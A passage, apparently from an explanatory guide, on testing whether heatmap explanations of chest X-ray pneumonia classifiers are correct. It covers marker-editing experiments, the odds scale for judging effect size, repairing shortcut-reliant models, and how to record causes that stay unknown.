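Network A relies on the marker, so the heatmap was right and the model needs repair. Network B can use either the marker or the border. Its heatmap correctly showed the marker but missed the border. An evaluator who removed only the marker would have wrongly rejected the explanation. With network C, the explanation method is most likely at fault, but the network could still be using a third cue.

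A reverse edit can help when X-rays might contain cues that nobody has thought of. The hospital selects X-rays that have no marker and that the network scores low for pneumonia, then adds the marker to them. Because their scores are low, these X-rays probably don't contain another cue that is enough by itself to produce a high score. If adding the marker raises the scores sharply, the network can use it after all. If it doesn't, the explanation method is more likely to be at fault, though the marker might matter only in combination with something else.

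A large effect can look small when probabilities are close to 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks about the same size as a fall from 0.90 to 0.89, but it reduces the odds from 999:1 to 99:1, while the other reduces them only from 9:1 to about 8:1. Evaluators should therefore compare the odds as well. They should also repeat the edits on many X-rays, since the result for one may not hold for others.

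### Repairing the model

If the model is at fault, retraining it on data without the cue it relied on can fix the problem. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognize the direction of the X-ray beam. The network trained on the original X-rays became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images. Networks trained on X-rays without text performed well.

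Another option is to add edited images to the training data. In Xing and colleagues' comparison of repairs, changing the beam direction changed 59.3% of predictions by an unrepaired network trained with the strongest link. Adding X-rays with the direction reversed to the training data reduced this to 11.5%. But RadCF produced the images for both training and testing, so the network may have partly learned to ignore RadCF's own traces. Real X-rays of the same patient from both directions would be a stricter test.

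Better accuracy alone would not show that the repair had worked. In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) used a generator that can remove medical devices from chest X-rays or change the signs of disease. Adding its images to the training data raised a network's accuracy for fluid around the lungs from 0.80 to 0.88. But devices and fluid often appear together in the dataset, so a network could do well on its test images while still relying on the devices. The developers would need to remove the devices from test images and check whether the output still changes.

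### When the cause stays unknown

Some cues have no clear location to edit. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes the evidence that an image is synthetic as a texture spread across the picture. A blurred background poses a similar problem, and none of the attribution methods in the 2022 planted-cue study reliably revealed that a network relied on it.

Even when cues have clear locations, there can be too many combinations to test them all. Ten suspicious regions can be removed in 1,023 combinations. A hospital that buys a model may be unable to retrain it or obtain its training data, and then it can't build a close copy with a planted cue. Two editing programs may give conflicting results, with no independent way to tell which one changed only the marker.

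In such cases the hospital should record the cause as undetermined and list the possibilities that remain. If network C's developers can't rule out a third cue, for example, they have no good reason to retrain the model or to declare the heatmap false. The hospital can still withhold the heatmap from radiologists until there is better evidence. It should decide separately whether the model is safe to use, because hiding the heatmap doesn't remove any shortcut the model uses.
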